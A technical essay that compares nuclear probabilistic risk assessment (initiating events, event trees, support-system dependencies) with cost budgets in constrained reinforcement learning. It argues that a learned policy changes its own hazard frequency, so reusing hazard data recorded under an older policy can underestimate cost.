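# When a learned policy creates its own hazards: hazard frequency, conditional failure and cost budgets in constrained reinforcement learning

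## Risk as frequency times conditional probability, and cost in a constrained decision process

Probabilistic risk assessment estimates the risk of accidents that are too rare to measure by counting. For a nuclear power plant, analysts list the disturbances that could start an accident, estimate how often each one occurs, and multiply by the probability that the plant's safeguards then fail. In constrained reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot. It must earn as much reward as it can while keeping its average safety cost under a fixed limit. The two fields rarely use the same terms, but their calculations have nearly the same form, in which the number of dangerous situations is multiplied by the average cost of each.

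Nuclear risk assessment and constrained reinforcement learning differ in where dangerous situations come from. A reactor's emergency pumps have no effect on how often a storm brings down the power lines. A learned controller picks every action, before a dangerous situation as well as during it, so it affects both how often these situations arise and how much cost they incur. This casts doubt on the nuclear practice of estimating hazard frequency and the conditional probability of failure separately.

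### The nuclear sum

An initiating event is a disturbance that starts a possible accident sequence and requires the safeguards to respond. *Defining initiating events for purposes of probabilistic safety assessment* (1993), a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), adds that the event can lead to severe core damage unless automatic systems or operators bring the plant to a safe and steady state. Typical examples are a broken coolant pipe, an automatic turbine shutdown (a turbine trip) and the loss of grid power. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 introduced the concept together with the event tree.

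An event tree maps what can follow one initiating event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) illustrates this in its glossary of risk terms with a parachute jump as the initiating event. The tree branches first on whether the main chute works and then, if it fails, on whether the reserve chute works. The jumper floats to the ground on two of the three paths and has an accident on the third, where both chutes fail.

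This example tree starts with a reactor losing its grid connection. The frequency is realistic, since the IAEA guide cites a US study that found 55 such losses in 533 plant-years, or about 0.1 a year. The two failure probabilities are invented: the emergency generators fail to start in 1 case out of 100, and when they fail, the grid comes back too late in 1 case out of 10.

| Path after the loss of grid power | Calculation | Frequency per year |
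|---|---|---|
| Generators start | 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.099 |
| Generators fail, grid returns in time | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 0.0009 |
| Generators fail, grid returns too late: core damage | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.0001 |

Given that the grid connection is lost, then, the probability of core damage is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. A full assessment has one such tree for every initiating event and adds up the results:

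$$R = \sum_i \lambda_i \, P(\text{damage} \mid i)$$

Here $\lambda_i$ is the frequency of initiating event $i$ and $R$ is the core damage frequency. The IAEA guide uses the same product to warn that omitting an initiating event makes the estimate of $R$ too low by that event's frequency times the conditional probability that the safety systems fail.

Adding two more initiating events to the invented plant gives a very small but complete risk assessment. The frequencies again follow the IAEA guide, while the conditional probabilities are made up. The guide gives about 7 turbine trips a year for US boiling-water reactors, in data that end in 1981, and most of the studies it compares put the frequency of a large pipe break between 0.0001 and 0.001 a year.

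| Initiating event | $\lambda_i$ per year | $P(\text{damage} \mid i)$ | Product per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Turbine trip | 7 | 0.000001 | 0.000007 |
| Large pipe break | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 0.000003 |
| Sum $R$ | | | 0.00011 |

The NRC's objective is a core damage frequency below 0.0001 a year, according to *PRA Basics for Regulatory Applications* (Calley and Knudsen, 2016), the slides of a training course for the NRC. The invented plant's total is 10% above this limit. Halving either the frequency of grid losses or the chance that the generators fail to start would bring the total down to 0.00006. The two changes have the same effect because each halves one factor and leaves the other alone.

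Calley and Knudsen assign a frequency only to the initiating event. A frequency counts events per unit of time and can exceed one. They assign every other event in the assessment a probability, which lies between zero and one and always depends on some condition.

The word "conditional" matters here because safeguards often share parts. In one of the course's examples, a disturbance occurs ten times a year, and an accident sequence requires two systems to fail after it. The first system fails if a water tank or either of two pumps fails. The second fails if the same tank or its own single pump fails. Each pump fails with probability 0.01 and the tank with probability 0.00001. Both systems fail if the tank fails, or if the second system's pump fails along with either of the first system's pumps. The probability of this is 0.00001 + 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.00021, which gives 0.0021 accident sequences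 a year. Calculating the two systems' failure probabilities separately and multiplying them would give about 0.0002, which leaves out nearly all of the tank's contribution. Event trees, combined with component models, handle this kind of dependence well because all of it is contained in $P(\text{damage} \mid i)$. Initiating events that depend on the safeguards, or disable some of them, need special treatment.

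The two factors usually come from different evidence. Analysts estimate the frequencies by counting occurrences in operating records or, for very rare events, by using expert opinion or data from other industries. They estimate the conditional probabilities with fault trees, diagrams that break a system's failure down into failures of its components. In a reactor safety report from EDF Energy, fault trees give the failure probabilities of the systems, and event trees use these to calculate a core damage frequency for each initiating event. In Idaho National Laboratory's *Initiating events reference material*, analysts likewise start the tree with the observed frequency of an initial fault, then estimate the probabilities of later events from data on what followed such faults.

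This indirect method is used because accidents are rare. Calley and Knudsen note that insurers estimate accident frequencies directly from statistics, which requires a large record of accidents, and that the commercial nuclear industry fortunately has no such record.

However, an observed frequency depends on how the plant was run. In the IAEA guide's data for boiling-water reactors, turbine trips occurred at a rate of 13.4 per year in a plant's first year of operation and 6.4 per year afterwards. An analyst who used the first figure for a mature plant would overestimate the trip frequency by a factor of two, even before considering equipment failures.

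### Expected cost and its budget

A Markov decision process models a sequence of decisions. At each step the system is in some state $s$. For a warehouse robot, the state might be its position and speed and the positions of nearby people. The controller takes an action $a$, such as braking or turning, and the system moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. That probability depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include everything from the past that affects what happens next. A policy, written $\pi$, is the controller's rule for choosing an action in each state. It may randomise, in which case $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. An episode is one run of the system from start to finish, such as one shift in the warehouse.

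Each step brings a reward $r(s,a)$ for useful work. In a constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP) each step also brings a cost $c(s,a)$, which keeps a separate account of harm. If the cost is 1 when the robot hits someone and 0 otherwise, the total over an episode is the number of collisions. The expected cost of a policy over an episode of $T$ steps is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} c(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

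and the task is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy $J(\pi) \le d$. The number $d$ is the budget. *Operator Splitting for Convex Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes limits of this form as arguably the most studied constraints in the field, and lists finance, power grids and walking robots among the applications. One attraction is that the designer doesn't have to decide how much reward a collision is worth, as she would if reward and cost went into a single weighted sum.

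The budget limits an average, so a policy with $J(\pi) = 0.002$ produces about two collisions in a thousand episodes, at unpredictable times. $J$ is the expected number of collisions per episode, not the probability of a collision, although the two are nearly equal when $J$ is small. The same distinction applies to core damage frequencies. Calley and Knudsen consider 100 plants that run for 40 years, each with a core damage frequency of 0.0001 a year. The expected number of core damage accidents is 0.4, and the probability of at least one is 0.33.

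Many papers discount later costs, multiplying the cost at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ just below 1. Altman treats discounted cost as a special case of total cost in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*. One way to see why is to imagine that the episode stops with probability $1-\gamma$ after every step. A cost at step $t$ then counts only if the episode lasts that long, which has probability $\gamma^t$.

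### The occupancy measure

There is a second way to write the expected cost, and it says more about where the cost comes from. The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected number of times, possibly discounted, that the policy $\pi$ visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\; a_t = a)$$

With $\gamma = 1$ and a fixed episode length this is a plain expected count, and the counts over all states and actions add up to $T$. Each visit to $(s,a)$ costs $c(s,a)$, so the expected cost, discounted in the same way, is the number of visits times the cost per visit, summed over everything that can happen:

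$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_\pi(s,a)\, c(s,a)$$

This formula is linear in $\rho_\pi$, so doubling every visit count doubles the cost. Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023), crediting Altman, explain that the expected reward is also linear in $\rho_\pi$, and that the constrained problem becomes a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem, with the visit counts as its unknowns.

The visit counts aren't free to take any values, however. *Linear programming formulation*, a chapter of online notes, sets out the programme for discounted costs, and besides the budget it contains one balance equation per state:

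$$\sum_{a} \rho_\pi(s',a) = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \rho_\pi(s,a)$$

Here $p_0(s')$ is the probability that an episode starts in $s'$. The system visits a state only as often as it starts there or arrives from another state. So changing the robot's behaviour in one aisle also changes how often it visits some other states. If it turns left more often, for example, it spends more time in the states that a left turn leads to.

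When the model is finite and fully known, solving the programme yields an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose actions at random. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* proves that such policies suffice in a much more general setting. If episodes have a fixed length, the state must include the step number. In practice, the programme quickly becomes too large to solve or $P$ is unknown, so designers use reinforcement learning, which improves a policy using sampled episodes.

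### Hazard entries in place of initiating events

To compare this with the nuclear sum, we call the set of dangerous states the hazard set $H$. For example, $H$ might contain every state in which a person is within the robot's stopping distance. A hazard entry is a transition from a state outside $H$ to one inside it, and it corresponds to an initiating event. The cost incurred from then until the system leaves $H$ or the episode ends corresponds to the conditional damage probability.

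In the NRC's glossary, a "hazard" is something, such as an earthquake, that causes an initiating event, such as the loss of the plant's outside power. For a controller, a hazard is instead a dangerous state that the system itself can be in.

| Nuclear risk assessment | Constrained MDP |
|---|---|
| Initiating event | Hazard entry |
| Frequency $\lambda_i$ per year | Entry frequency $N(\pi)$ per episode |
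| $P(\text{damage} \mid i)$ | Conditional cost $G$ of an entry under $\pi$ |
| Core damage frequency $R$ | Expected cost $J(\pi)$ |
| Objective, 0.0001 a year | Budget $d$ |

Now give the robot some numbers, all of them invented. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. It starts outside the hazard set, and every collision happens inside. The robot enters the hazard set 2 times per episode on average, and an entry leads to a failure, meaning a collision, with probability 0.001. The expected cost is then

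$$J(\pi) = N(\pi) \times G = 2 \times 0.001 = 0.002$$

failures per episode. The budget is also 0.002, so the policy passes with nothing to spare.

The occupancy measure gives the same total. Suppose the robot stays in the hazard set for an average of 5 steps per entry, and the expected number of failures is 0.0002 for each of those steps. The robot then spends an average of 10 of its 1,000 steps in the hazard set, so the expected number of failures is 10 × 0.0002 = 0.002.

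Splitting the cost into entries and consequences would greatly reduce testing. The robot's designers would need about 5,000 episodes, or 5 million steps, to observe ten failures directly. They could instead run 100 episodes, which would yield around 200 hazard entries, enough for a fair estimate of $N$. They could then restart a simulator from each recorded entry 50 times and run it only until the robot is out of danger. That makes 10,000 trials of 5 steps each, in which they would also expect ten failures. In total, this takes 150,000 steps, about a thirtieth of the direct test. If the designers later improved the robot's emergency braking, they might hope to rerun only the short trials and keep the old value of $N$, much as a nuclear analyst keeps the frequency of grid losses when a plant buys better generators.

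In the nuclear sum, the analyst looks up $\lambda_i$ in a record, but in the constrained MDP both $N$ and $G$ depend on the policy $\pi$. The policy that brakes in front of a person also chose the aisle and the speed a minute earlier, and retraining can change all of these choices at once. It is therefore unclear whether the two factors can still be estimated separately.

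## How nuclear risk assessment treats initiating events that depend on the safeguards

Some initiating events begin in equipment that the safeguards also need. Nuclear analysts have known this since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and the conditional probability in the nuclear sum can account for it. They have methods for analyzing shared equipment, as well as the people and control systems that cause disturbances. These methods all take the plant's control rules as given, which limits their use for a learned controller.

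### When the event disables a safeguard

In many plants, one water system cools pumps and motors throughout the plant. If it stops, the reactor has to shut down, and the emergency injection pumps, which put water back into the reactor, may overheat because the same system cools them.

The standard term for an initiating event that depends on the safeguards is a support-system initiating event. EPRI's *Support System Initiating Events* (2008), a guideline that the Electric Power Research Institute wrote with the NRC, defines it as an event that challenges a reactor safety function, leads to a reactor trip (an emergency shutdown), and disables at least part of a system that would normally respond to the trip. Typical cases are the loss of an electrical bus, compressed air for instruments, or cooling water. If a fault trips the reactor but leaves the responding systems intact, analysts group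 it with ordinary trips.

In an invented example, a plant loses its cooling water 0.002 times a year. Its injection system fails with probability 0.001. A backup of a different design, which needs no cooling water, fails with probability 0.01. The core is damaged only if both systems fail.

| Assumption | Calculation | Core damage per year |
|---|---|---|
| Injection fails independently of the event | 0.002 × 0.001 × 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
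| The event also disables injection | 0.002 × 1 × 0.01 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |

The second result is a thousand times the first and takes up a fifth of the NRC's objective of 0.0001 a year. The nuclear sum is still correct, because it uses the probability of damage *given* the event. The first row is wrong because it uses the injection system's everyday failure probability, when the probability given the event is 1. The dependence also changes which improvements are worth making. Making the injection pumps ten times more reliable would not reduce the frequency of this accident sequence, but halving the failures of the cooling system would halve it.

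### Calculating the frequency from the equipment

Total losses of cooling water are rare, and cooling systems differ from plant to plant, so operating records provide little data for estimating how often these losses occur. Analysts often calculate the frequency with a fault tree instead. An ordinary fault tree gives the probability that a system fails during a fixed period after a trip, usually 24 hours. A frequency calculation must also track which component fails first, because later failures can cause a total loss only if they happen before the first component is back in service.

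Lin (2018), in *On the Calculation of Unit Trip Frequency*, gives the formula for a system with one running pump and one on standby:

$$f = \lambda_R \left[ P_S + \left(1 - e^{-\lambda_S \tau_R}\right) \right]$$

Here $\lambda_R$ is the yearly failure rate of the running pump and $\tau_R$ is the time needed to restore it. $P_S$ is the probability that the standby pump fails to start, and $\lambda_S$ is its failure rate once it runs. The formula multiplies the rate of the first failure by the probability of a second one during the repair.

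These numbers, also invented, give the frequency used above. Each pump fails 0.4 times per year of running, or about 0.0011 times a day. The standby pump fails to start 4 times in 1,000, and a repair takes 24 hours. The frequency is 0.4 × (0.004 + 0.0011), or about 0.002 a year. If repairs took three days, it would rise to about 0.003. So the frequency of this initiating event depends on a standby pump and a repair crew, both of which an outsider might count as safeguards.

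With two running pumps, either can fail first, so Lin adds the frequencies of the two orders. For the same pumps this gives 2 × 0.4 × 0.0011, or about 0.0009 a year. A common shortcut multiplies the probability that both pumps fail within one 24-hour period by 365. Here it gives half the right answer, because it misses cases where the second pump fails in the next period. EPRI advises against this multiplier method because such a large factor can invalidate the approximations in the risk software.

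One cause, such as a maintenance error, can also disable both pumps. Analysts add a separate term for this, but they estimate it mostly from data on standby equipment over short periods. EPRI found that extrapolating these data to a full year often gives higher frequencies than the industry has seen. The American standard for these assessments therefore requires analysts to compare their calculated frequencies with general industry data and explain the differences.

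### Carrying the shared failure into the event tree

A correct frequency isn't enough, because the event tree also needs to know which failures caused the event. Suppose the invented plant's backup system draws its power from the same electrical bus as the standby cooling pump, and that this bus is dead with probability 0.0001. There are now two ways to lose the cooling water:

| Causes of the loss | Frequency per year | Probability that the backup fails | Core damage per year |
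|---|---|---|---|
| Running pump fails, standby pump fails | 0.4 × 0.0051 = 0.00204 | 0.01 | 0.00002 |
| Running pump fails, bus is dead | 0.4 × 0.0001 = 0.00004 | 1 | 0.00004 |

The total core damage frequency is 0.00006 a year. The dead bus accounts for two thirds of that, though it causes only 2% of the cooling losses. An analyst who used only the combined frequency of cooling losses, 0.00208 a year, and multiplied it by the backup's ordinary failure probability would get about 0.00002.

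The NRC handles this with the "explicit event" method, which EPRI also recommends. According to the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its risk analysts, this method can carry the failures that caused the event through the event tree as named items. If the dead bus appears both among the causes and in the backup's fault tree, the software counts it only once, like the water tank that two safeguards shared earlier. For a running pump, the model needs two linked entries, one for the yearly frequency with which its failure starts the event and one for the probability that it fails in the hours afterwards. When analysts assess an actual loss of cooling, they have to mark both as failed.

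Parts of this remain unsettled even for ordinary pumps and cables, whose connections are shown on drawings. If the failure of one electrical bus trips the plant, a similar bus that the safeguards need may share the same defect, so its failure probability should arguably rise. In 2008, EPRI found no industry consensus on how to model this, and the NRC handbook of December 2025 still lists the conditional treatment of common causes in these fault trees among its open technical issues. The handbook also warns that the method may underestimate how much the event frequency rises while a running pump is out of service.

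### Operators and the operating record

People also start accident sequences, for example when an operator closes the wrong valve or a technician trips a breaker during a test. Analysts of human error usually separate mistakes made before an initiating event, mistakes that cause one, and mistakes in the response. They model the first and third kinds in detail but seldom model the second, because counts of past events already include those mistakes.

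These events are counted only if analysts don't filter them out. The IAEA guide describes a study of grid losses that recommended excluding several losses during shutdown because they were impossible at power. According to the guide, these were presumably inadvertent human errors and should be counted. A later NRC study, the source of the grid-loss frequency used earlier, included such losses. It also sorted losses by whether severe weather, the grid or the plant's own hardware caused them. Losses that began in the plant were the most frequent, although most lasted less than half an hour, so the plant itself is partly responsible for what is usually a textbook example of an outside disturbance.

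A frequency estimated from operating records depends on the operators, control systems and maintenance of the plants on record. Nuclear analysts can adjust for some changes in these, such as the extra trips in a plant's first year. One assessment in the IAEA guide gave the first year a weight of 1/35 and later years a weight of 34/35. This correction is reasonable because many plants have already had a first year, and the next plant's will probably be similar. A newly trained policy has no comparable record, because records made under an older policy or human operators describe different behaviour, even in the same plant.

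### Credit for a control system that caused the event

In layer of protection analysis, a simplified form of the event tree used in the chemical and oil industries, each safeguard reduces the estimated risk by a fixed factor. Analysts leave out any safeguard that the initiating failure could also disable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a level controller fails 0.1 times a year and that each failure would overfill a tank if no safeguard worked. An alarm in the same control computer fails to prompt the operator in time in 1 case out of 10, and a separate shutdown valve fails in 1 case out of 100. Counting both safeguards gives 0.0001 overflows a year. But the fault that broke the controller may also have disabled the alarm, so analysts count only the valve, which gives 0.001 overflows a year.

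*Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), from the Center for Chemical Process Safety, sets out the strict version of the method, which gives no credit to a control system whose failure started the event. The 2016 edition of the international standard IEC 61511 is slightly more lenient. It allows credit of up to a factor of ten for one protection layer inside an ordinary control system that caused the event, provided that the layer is independent of the part that failed. The standard also doesn't let analysts assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 0.00001 times an hour, or about once in 11 years.

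Under a strict reading of the rule, the warehouse robot's policy would get no credit for braking in front of a person it had approached, so a separate emergency brake would have to achieve the conditional failure probability of 0.001 on its own. This would be safe but expensive. The rule also fits the robot imperfectly, because it is about a control system that has failed. A policy can work exactly as trained and still enter the hazard set twice per episode because the shortest route passes close to people.

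IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, separates safety functions by how often they have to act. A function is in low-demand mode if demands come at most once a year, and in high-demand mode if they come more often. A function in continuous mode keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation. The standard rates low-demand functions by their average probability of failure on demand, and functions in the other two modes by their frequency of dangerous failures per hour. BMW has applied the low-demand and continuous modes to automated driving.

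A shutdown valve that can seize up unnoticed shows why two measures are needed. In this invented example, the valve seizes 0.02 times a year, and a yearly test finds and repairs the fault. A seized valve has been stuck for half a year on average by the time of the test, so the valve is out of action 1% of the time. With one demand every ten years, the expected number of accidents is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year. With ten demands a year, the same calculation gives 0.1 accidents a year, which is impossible because the valve seizes only 0.02 times a year and the first failed demand reveals the fault. The true figure is just under 0.02, so the same valve's probability of failure per demand has fallen from about 0.01 to about 0.002.

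The conditional probability therefore depends on the demand frequency, even for a simple device. An analyst who measured the probability at one frequency and used it at another would be wrong by a factor of five. A learned policy operates in continuous mode because it picks an action at every step. The robot's emergency brake, used twice a shift, would be in high-demand mode.

### Modelling the plant and its controls together

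An event tree fixes the order of events in advance and gives each branch a single probability. This works poorly when timing matters or when the controls respond to the accident as it develops. In the second case, the branch probability depends on the control law. In an invented example, a relief valve has a 0.001 chance of sticking open each time it operates. If the pressure controller is gentle and the valve operates twice during a disturbance, the chance that it sticks is about 0.002, compared with about 0.02 if the controller lets the pressure swing and the valve operates 20 times.

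Dynamic risk assessment calculates the physics and the component failures together. Devooght and Smidts gave it a general form in *Probabilistic Reactor Dynamics I* (1992), under the name of continuous event trees. They describe the plant by its physical variables $x$, such as temperatures and pressures, and by its configuration $m$, which records which components work. While the configuration stays the same, the physics follow $dx/dt = f_m(x)$. Components fail, start or stop at rates $q_{m \to n}(x)$, which may depend on the physical conditions. The probability density $p_m(x,t)$ of finding the plant in condition $x$ and configuration $m$ at time $t$ then obeys

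$$\frac{\partial p_m}{\partial t} = -\nabla \cdot \left[ f_m(x)\, p_m \right] - \sum_{n \neq m} q_{m \to n}(x)\, p_m + \sum_{n \neq m} q_{n \to m}(x)\, p_n$$

The first term on the right describes how probability shifts as the plant's physical variables change. The second subtracts probability when a component changes state and the plant leaves configuration $m$, and the third adds it when the plant enters $m$ from another configuration. The physical variables and component states affect each other, since a hot pump fails sooner and a failed pump makes the plant hotter.

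Both $f_m$ and $q$ include parts of the control law. A rule that opens a valve as the water level drops is part of $f_m$, and one that starts a standby pump at a set pressure is part of $q$. The calculation therefore produces the disturbances that the controls cause, so analysts don't have to list them beforehand or look up their frequency. If we combine $x$ and $m$ into one state $s$, the model is very close to the Markov decision process of the previous section with a fixed policy $\pi$.

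The calculation is difficult because of its size. Ten components that can each either work or fail give 1,024 configurations, and each configuration has its own probability density over all the temperatures and pressures. In practice, analysts simulate many random histories, as Smidts and Devooght did for a fast-reactor transient in their companion paper. Rare accidents then require either a very large number of histories or special sampling methods.

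### Learned controllers in simulated reactors

According to *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), research on learned control of reactors goes back at least to the 1990s, and several recent studies found that reinforcement learning followed power changes better than conventional controllers with fixed settings. But a risk analyst can't tell from good tracking how often the plant will leave its safe limits.

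Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026), in *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning*, measured this in a simulated pressurised-water reactor that adjusts its power to demand. Their neural-network controllers learned to imitate an expert controller, a slow optimisation program that looks ahead and chooses how much boron or clean water to add to the coolant. This is imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but it still produces a learned policy that runs in a closed loop. The safety limit is on how unevenly power is spread along the height of the core. Each network ran 1,000 simulated periods of 48 hours, first alone and then as a source of starting guesses for the expert program.

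| Network | Average deviation from the expert's actions | Runs within the limit, alone | Runs within the limit, with the expert program |
|---|---|---|---|
| One encoder for all inputs | 0.80% | 94.1% | 100% |
| The same, larger | 0.98% | 92.2% | 99.6% |
| Separate encoders for slow, fast and external inputs | 0.78% | 97.8% | 100% |
| The same, trained for uncorrelated features | 0.68% | 95.3% | 100% |

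The expert program stayed within the limit in every run. Every row used the same simulated plant and limit, and only the network and its training differed, but the number of runs that broke the limit ranged from 22 to 78 in 1,000. The network that matched the expert's actions most closely broke it in 47 runs in 1,000, more than twice as many as the best network, so its accuracy would have been a poor guide to its safety. A year has about 183 periods of 48 hours, so a plant run this way all year by the network alone would break the limit in between 4 and 14 of them.

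This figure shows that the frequency of dangerous conditions can more than triple between controllers that all imitate the same expert to within 1%. It is not an entry frequency, because a run with ten violations counts the same as a run with one, and because exceeding this limit isn't the same as a reactor trip.

In a longer study, *Accelerating Nonlinear MPC by Behavior Cloning with Separated Timescales*, Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2026) trained each design 20 times and added a safety check. The network acts if its planned actions pass the check, and otherwise the expert program takes over. The expert was needed in less than 1.6% of time steps, and at least 99.8% of runs stayed within the limit. With unfamiliar patterns of power demand, the networks did much worse without the check, but the design with separate encoders still kept more than 98% of runs within the limit when it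 had the check.

A check of this kind depends on the accuracy of its plant model. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) combines reinforcement learning with a separate module that predicts the plant's response with a simplified model and corrects unsafe commands. In one demonstration, the model slightly underestimated a temperature change, and the module let through a command that broke a limit in the detailed simulator. A nuclear analyst would want to know whether the learned controller had been trained on the same simplified model, because both could then make the same mistake at the same time, much as two pumps powered by the same electrical bus can fail together.

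Event trees with named failures could represent that shared model, and a dynamic assessment could include the trained network as its control law, but each calculation would apply to only one network. Retraining would change $f_m$ while leaving the pumps and cables the same. The analyst would have to run the dynamic assessment again, and the old trip records would come from a controller that the plant no longer uses. None of these methods predicts the new hazard frequency from the old one.

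## How a policy changes the frequency, mix and timing of hazards

A policy's expected cost equals its expected number of hazard entries times the average cost per entry, even if the policy causes every hazard itself. But this calculation can be wrong if either number was measured under a different policy.

### Splitting the cost by hazard entry

Suppose that cost arises only inside the hazard set $H$ and that every episode starts outside it, as with the warehouse robot. Each costly step then belongs to exactly one stay in $H$, and each stay begins with one hazard entry. We can therefore add up the cost stay by stay instead of step by step. If $C_t$ is the cost from an entry at step $t$ until the system leaves $H$ or the episode ends, then

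$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} c(s_t,a_t)\right] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t \ge 1} \mathbf{1}\{s_{t-1} \notin H,\; s_t \in H\}\; C_t\right]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 at an entry and 0 at every other step.

Next, sort the entries by the state $h$ in which they happen. The expected number of entries at $h$ per episode is

$$n(h;\pi) = \sum_{t \ge 1} \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_{t-1} \notin H,\; s_t = h)$$

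The average cost of such an entry, $G(h;\pi)$, depends on $h$ but not on how the system got there, because the state already includes everything from the past that matters. So $J(\pi)$ is the sum of $n(h;\pi)\,G(h;\pi)$ over all $h$. Writing $N(\pi)$ for the total number of entries and $\mu(h;\pi) = n(h;\pi)/N(\pi)$ for the fraction that happen at $h$ gives

$$J(\pi) = N(\pi) \times \sum_h \mu(h;\pi)\, G(h;\pi)$$

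Here $N$ is the entry frequency, $\mu$ is the entry mix and $G$ is the conditional cost. The robot's single failure probability of 0.001 per entry is the sum on the right, which averages over its entry mix.

The state has to include the step number for this to work. A robot that enters the hazard set at step 998 of 1,000 has two steps left to hit someone, while one that enters at step 500 has 500. Without the step number, the two entries would count as the same $h$ even though their expected costs differ. If the controller has memory of past events, the state has to include that too. Any costs outside $H$ need a separate term.

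Mathematicians use a related identity to study rare chemical reactions. *On the Hill relation and the mean reaction time for metastable processes* (2020) equates the mean time a process takes to get from one set of states to another with the inverse of the flux, which is the proportion of trajectories that cross per unit of time. It also uses the distribution of the states in which trajectories arrive, which resembles the entry mix. Unlike a molecule, which follows the same laws of motion in every experiment, the robot moves differently after retraining.

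The entry split is exact for any policy, provided $N$, $\mu$ and $G$ all come from that policy. It doesn't require hazards to be independent of each other or of the controller.

### Reusing old hazards for a new policy

The robot's designers hoped to save on testing by recording hazard entries once and then restarting the simulator from them whenever they improved the braking. This gives a fixed-frequency estimate, which combines the new policy's conditional cost with the old policy's frequency and mix. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$, it is

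$$F = N(\pi) \sum_h \mu(h;\pi)\, G(h;\pi')$$

Subtracting this from the true cost of the new policy gives the error:

$$J(\pi') - F = \sum_h \left[N(\pi')\,\mu(h;\pi') - N(\pi)\,\mu(h;\pi)\right] G(h;\pi')$$

The bracket is the change in the expected number of entries at $h$. The error is therefore the sum of these changes over $h$, each weighted by the cost of an entry at $h$ under the new policy.

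In the invented example, retraining halves the robot's failure probability per entry to 0.0005 but raises the number of entries from 2 to 8 per episode. We assume for now that all entries are equally dangerous. The fixed-frequency estimate is 2 × 0.0005 = 0.001 collisions per episode, half the budget of 0.002. The actual rate is 8 × 0.0005 = 0.004, twice the budget, so the estimate is too low by 6 × 0.0005 = 0.003. The new policy causes twice as many collisions as the old one, even though it is less likely to fail at each entry. At this failure probability, it could enter up to 4 hazards per episode without exceeding the budget.

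Running 100 full episodes of the new policy would have exposed the problem, because the designers would have recorded about 800 entries into the hazard set instead of 200. Restarting from the old entries would not have exposed it, however many restarts they ran. Restarts can also miss danger when the new policy enters the hazard set in states that the old one never reached. None of the short trials begin in those states, so the designers have not measured the conditional cost of those entries.

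Researchers still build estimates of this kind for automated cars. In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) model a car that moves between eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection, is driving fast, and must brake for a hazard. They take the transition rates from records of human driving and vary how often the automated car's perception or driving policy fails. If the car overlooks one hazard in a thousand, the modelled probability of a serious accident in 9,100 hours of driving is about 0.001. If it overlooks one in ten thousand, the probability is about a tenth of that. The accident probability falls in proportion to the failure rate because, in this model, a better car meets as many hazards as a worse one.

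Popov and colleagues define a road hazard as something external to the car, but they record one when a human driver decelerates at 2 metres per second squared or more. A driver who keeps a longer distance from the car ahead would decelerate this sharply less often, so the recorded frequency partly reflects how those people drove. In their conclusion, they acknowledge that perception errors may create hazardous conditions, and they recommend the model mainly for early design work, such as dividing an allowed failure probability among components. The model is less suitable for comparing two driving policies.

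*Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (2019), which predates this model, also uses human driving to estimate how often scenarios occur on the road. Its method chooses test scenarios by that frequency and by how challenging they are.

### Four ways to meet more hazards

A policy can raise its entry frequency by spending more time where entries are more likely. Suppose the robot enters the hazard set 0.01 times per step in the busy aisles near the packing tables and 0.001 times per step elsewhere. If it spends 111 of its 1,000 steps in the busy aisles, it averages about 2 entries per episode. If it learns to use the busy aisles more because they are shorter, and spends 778 steps there, it averages about 8. It still drives the same way in each aisle, so a test of each aisle separately would show no change.

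The policy can also keep thinner margins. The robot's stopping distance, which defines its hazard set, grows with the square of its speed. With a braking deceleration of 1 metre per second squared, the robot needs half a metre to stop from 1 metre per second and 2 metres to stop from twice that speed. Doubling its speed therefore makes the strip within stopping distance of its path four times as wide. On an open floor where people stand at random, the robot then meets about four times as many people in that strip over the same distance, which again raises the number of hazard-set entries from 2 to 8. Some of those entries happen when the robot speeds up near a person who hasn't moved.

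In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a paper from the driverless-taxi company Waymo, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues separate these margins from emergency driving. They use "conflict avoidance" for keeping a sufficient following distance, obeying speed limits and slowing where the view is blocked, and "collision avoidance" for the urgent braking or steering needed once a conflict has begun. Conflict avoidance mostly determines $N$ and $\mu$, and collision avoidance mostly determines $G$. The separation isn't perfect, because a car that enters a conflict at high speed also has less time to brake.

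Recovering from one hazard can cause the next. The robot might swerve around one person into the path of another, or stop so suddenly that someone pushing a trolley behind it has to jump aside. If every hazard, including those the robot causes, has a 75% chance of leading to another, each original hazard produces an average of 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4 entries, counting itself, so two produce 8. The short simulator trials would not include these later hazards, and the swerve would be recorded as a success, because the trials end as soon as the robot is out of danger.

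The boundary of $H$ determines which factor the damage counts toward. If the robot leaves the hazard set between the two people, reaching the second person adds to $N$, but if it is still inside, the same accident adds to $G$. An analyst must therefore settle on one definition of $H$ before comparing two policies.

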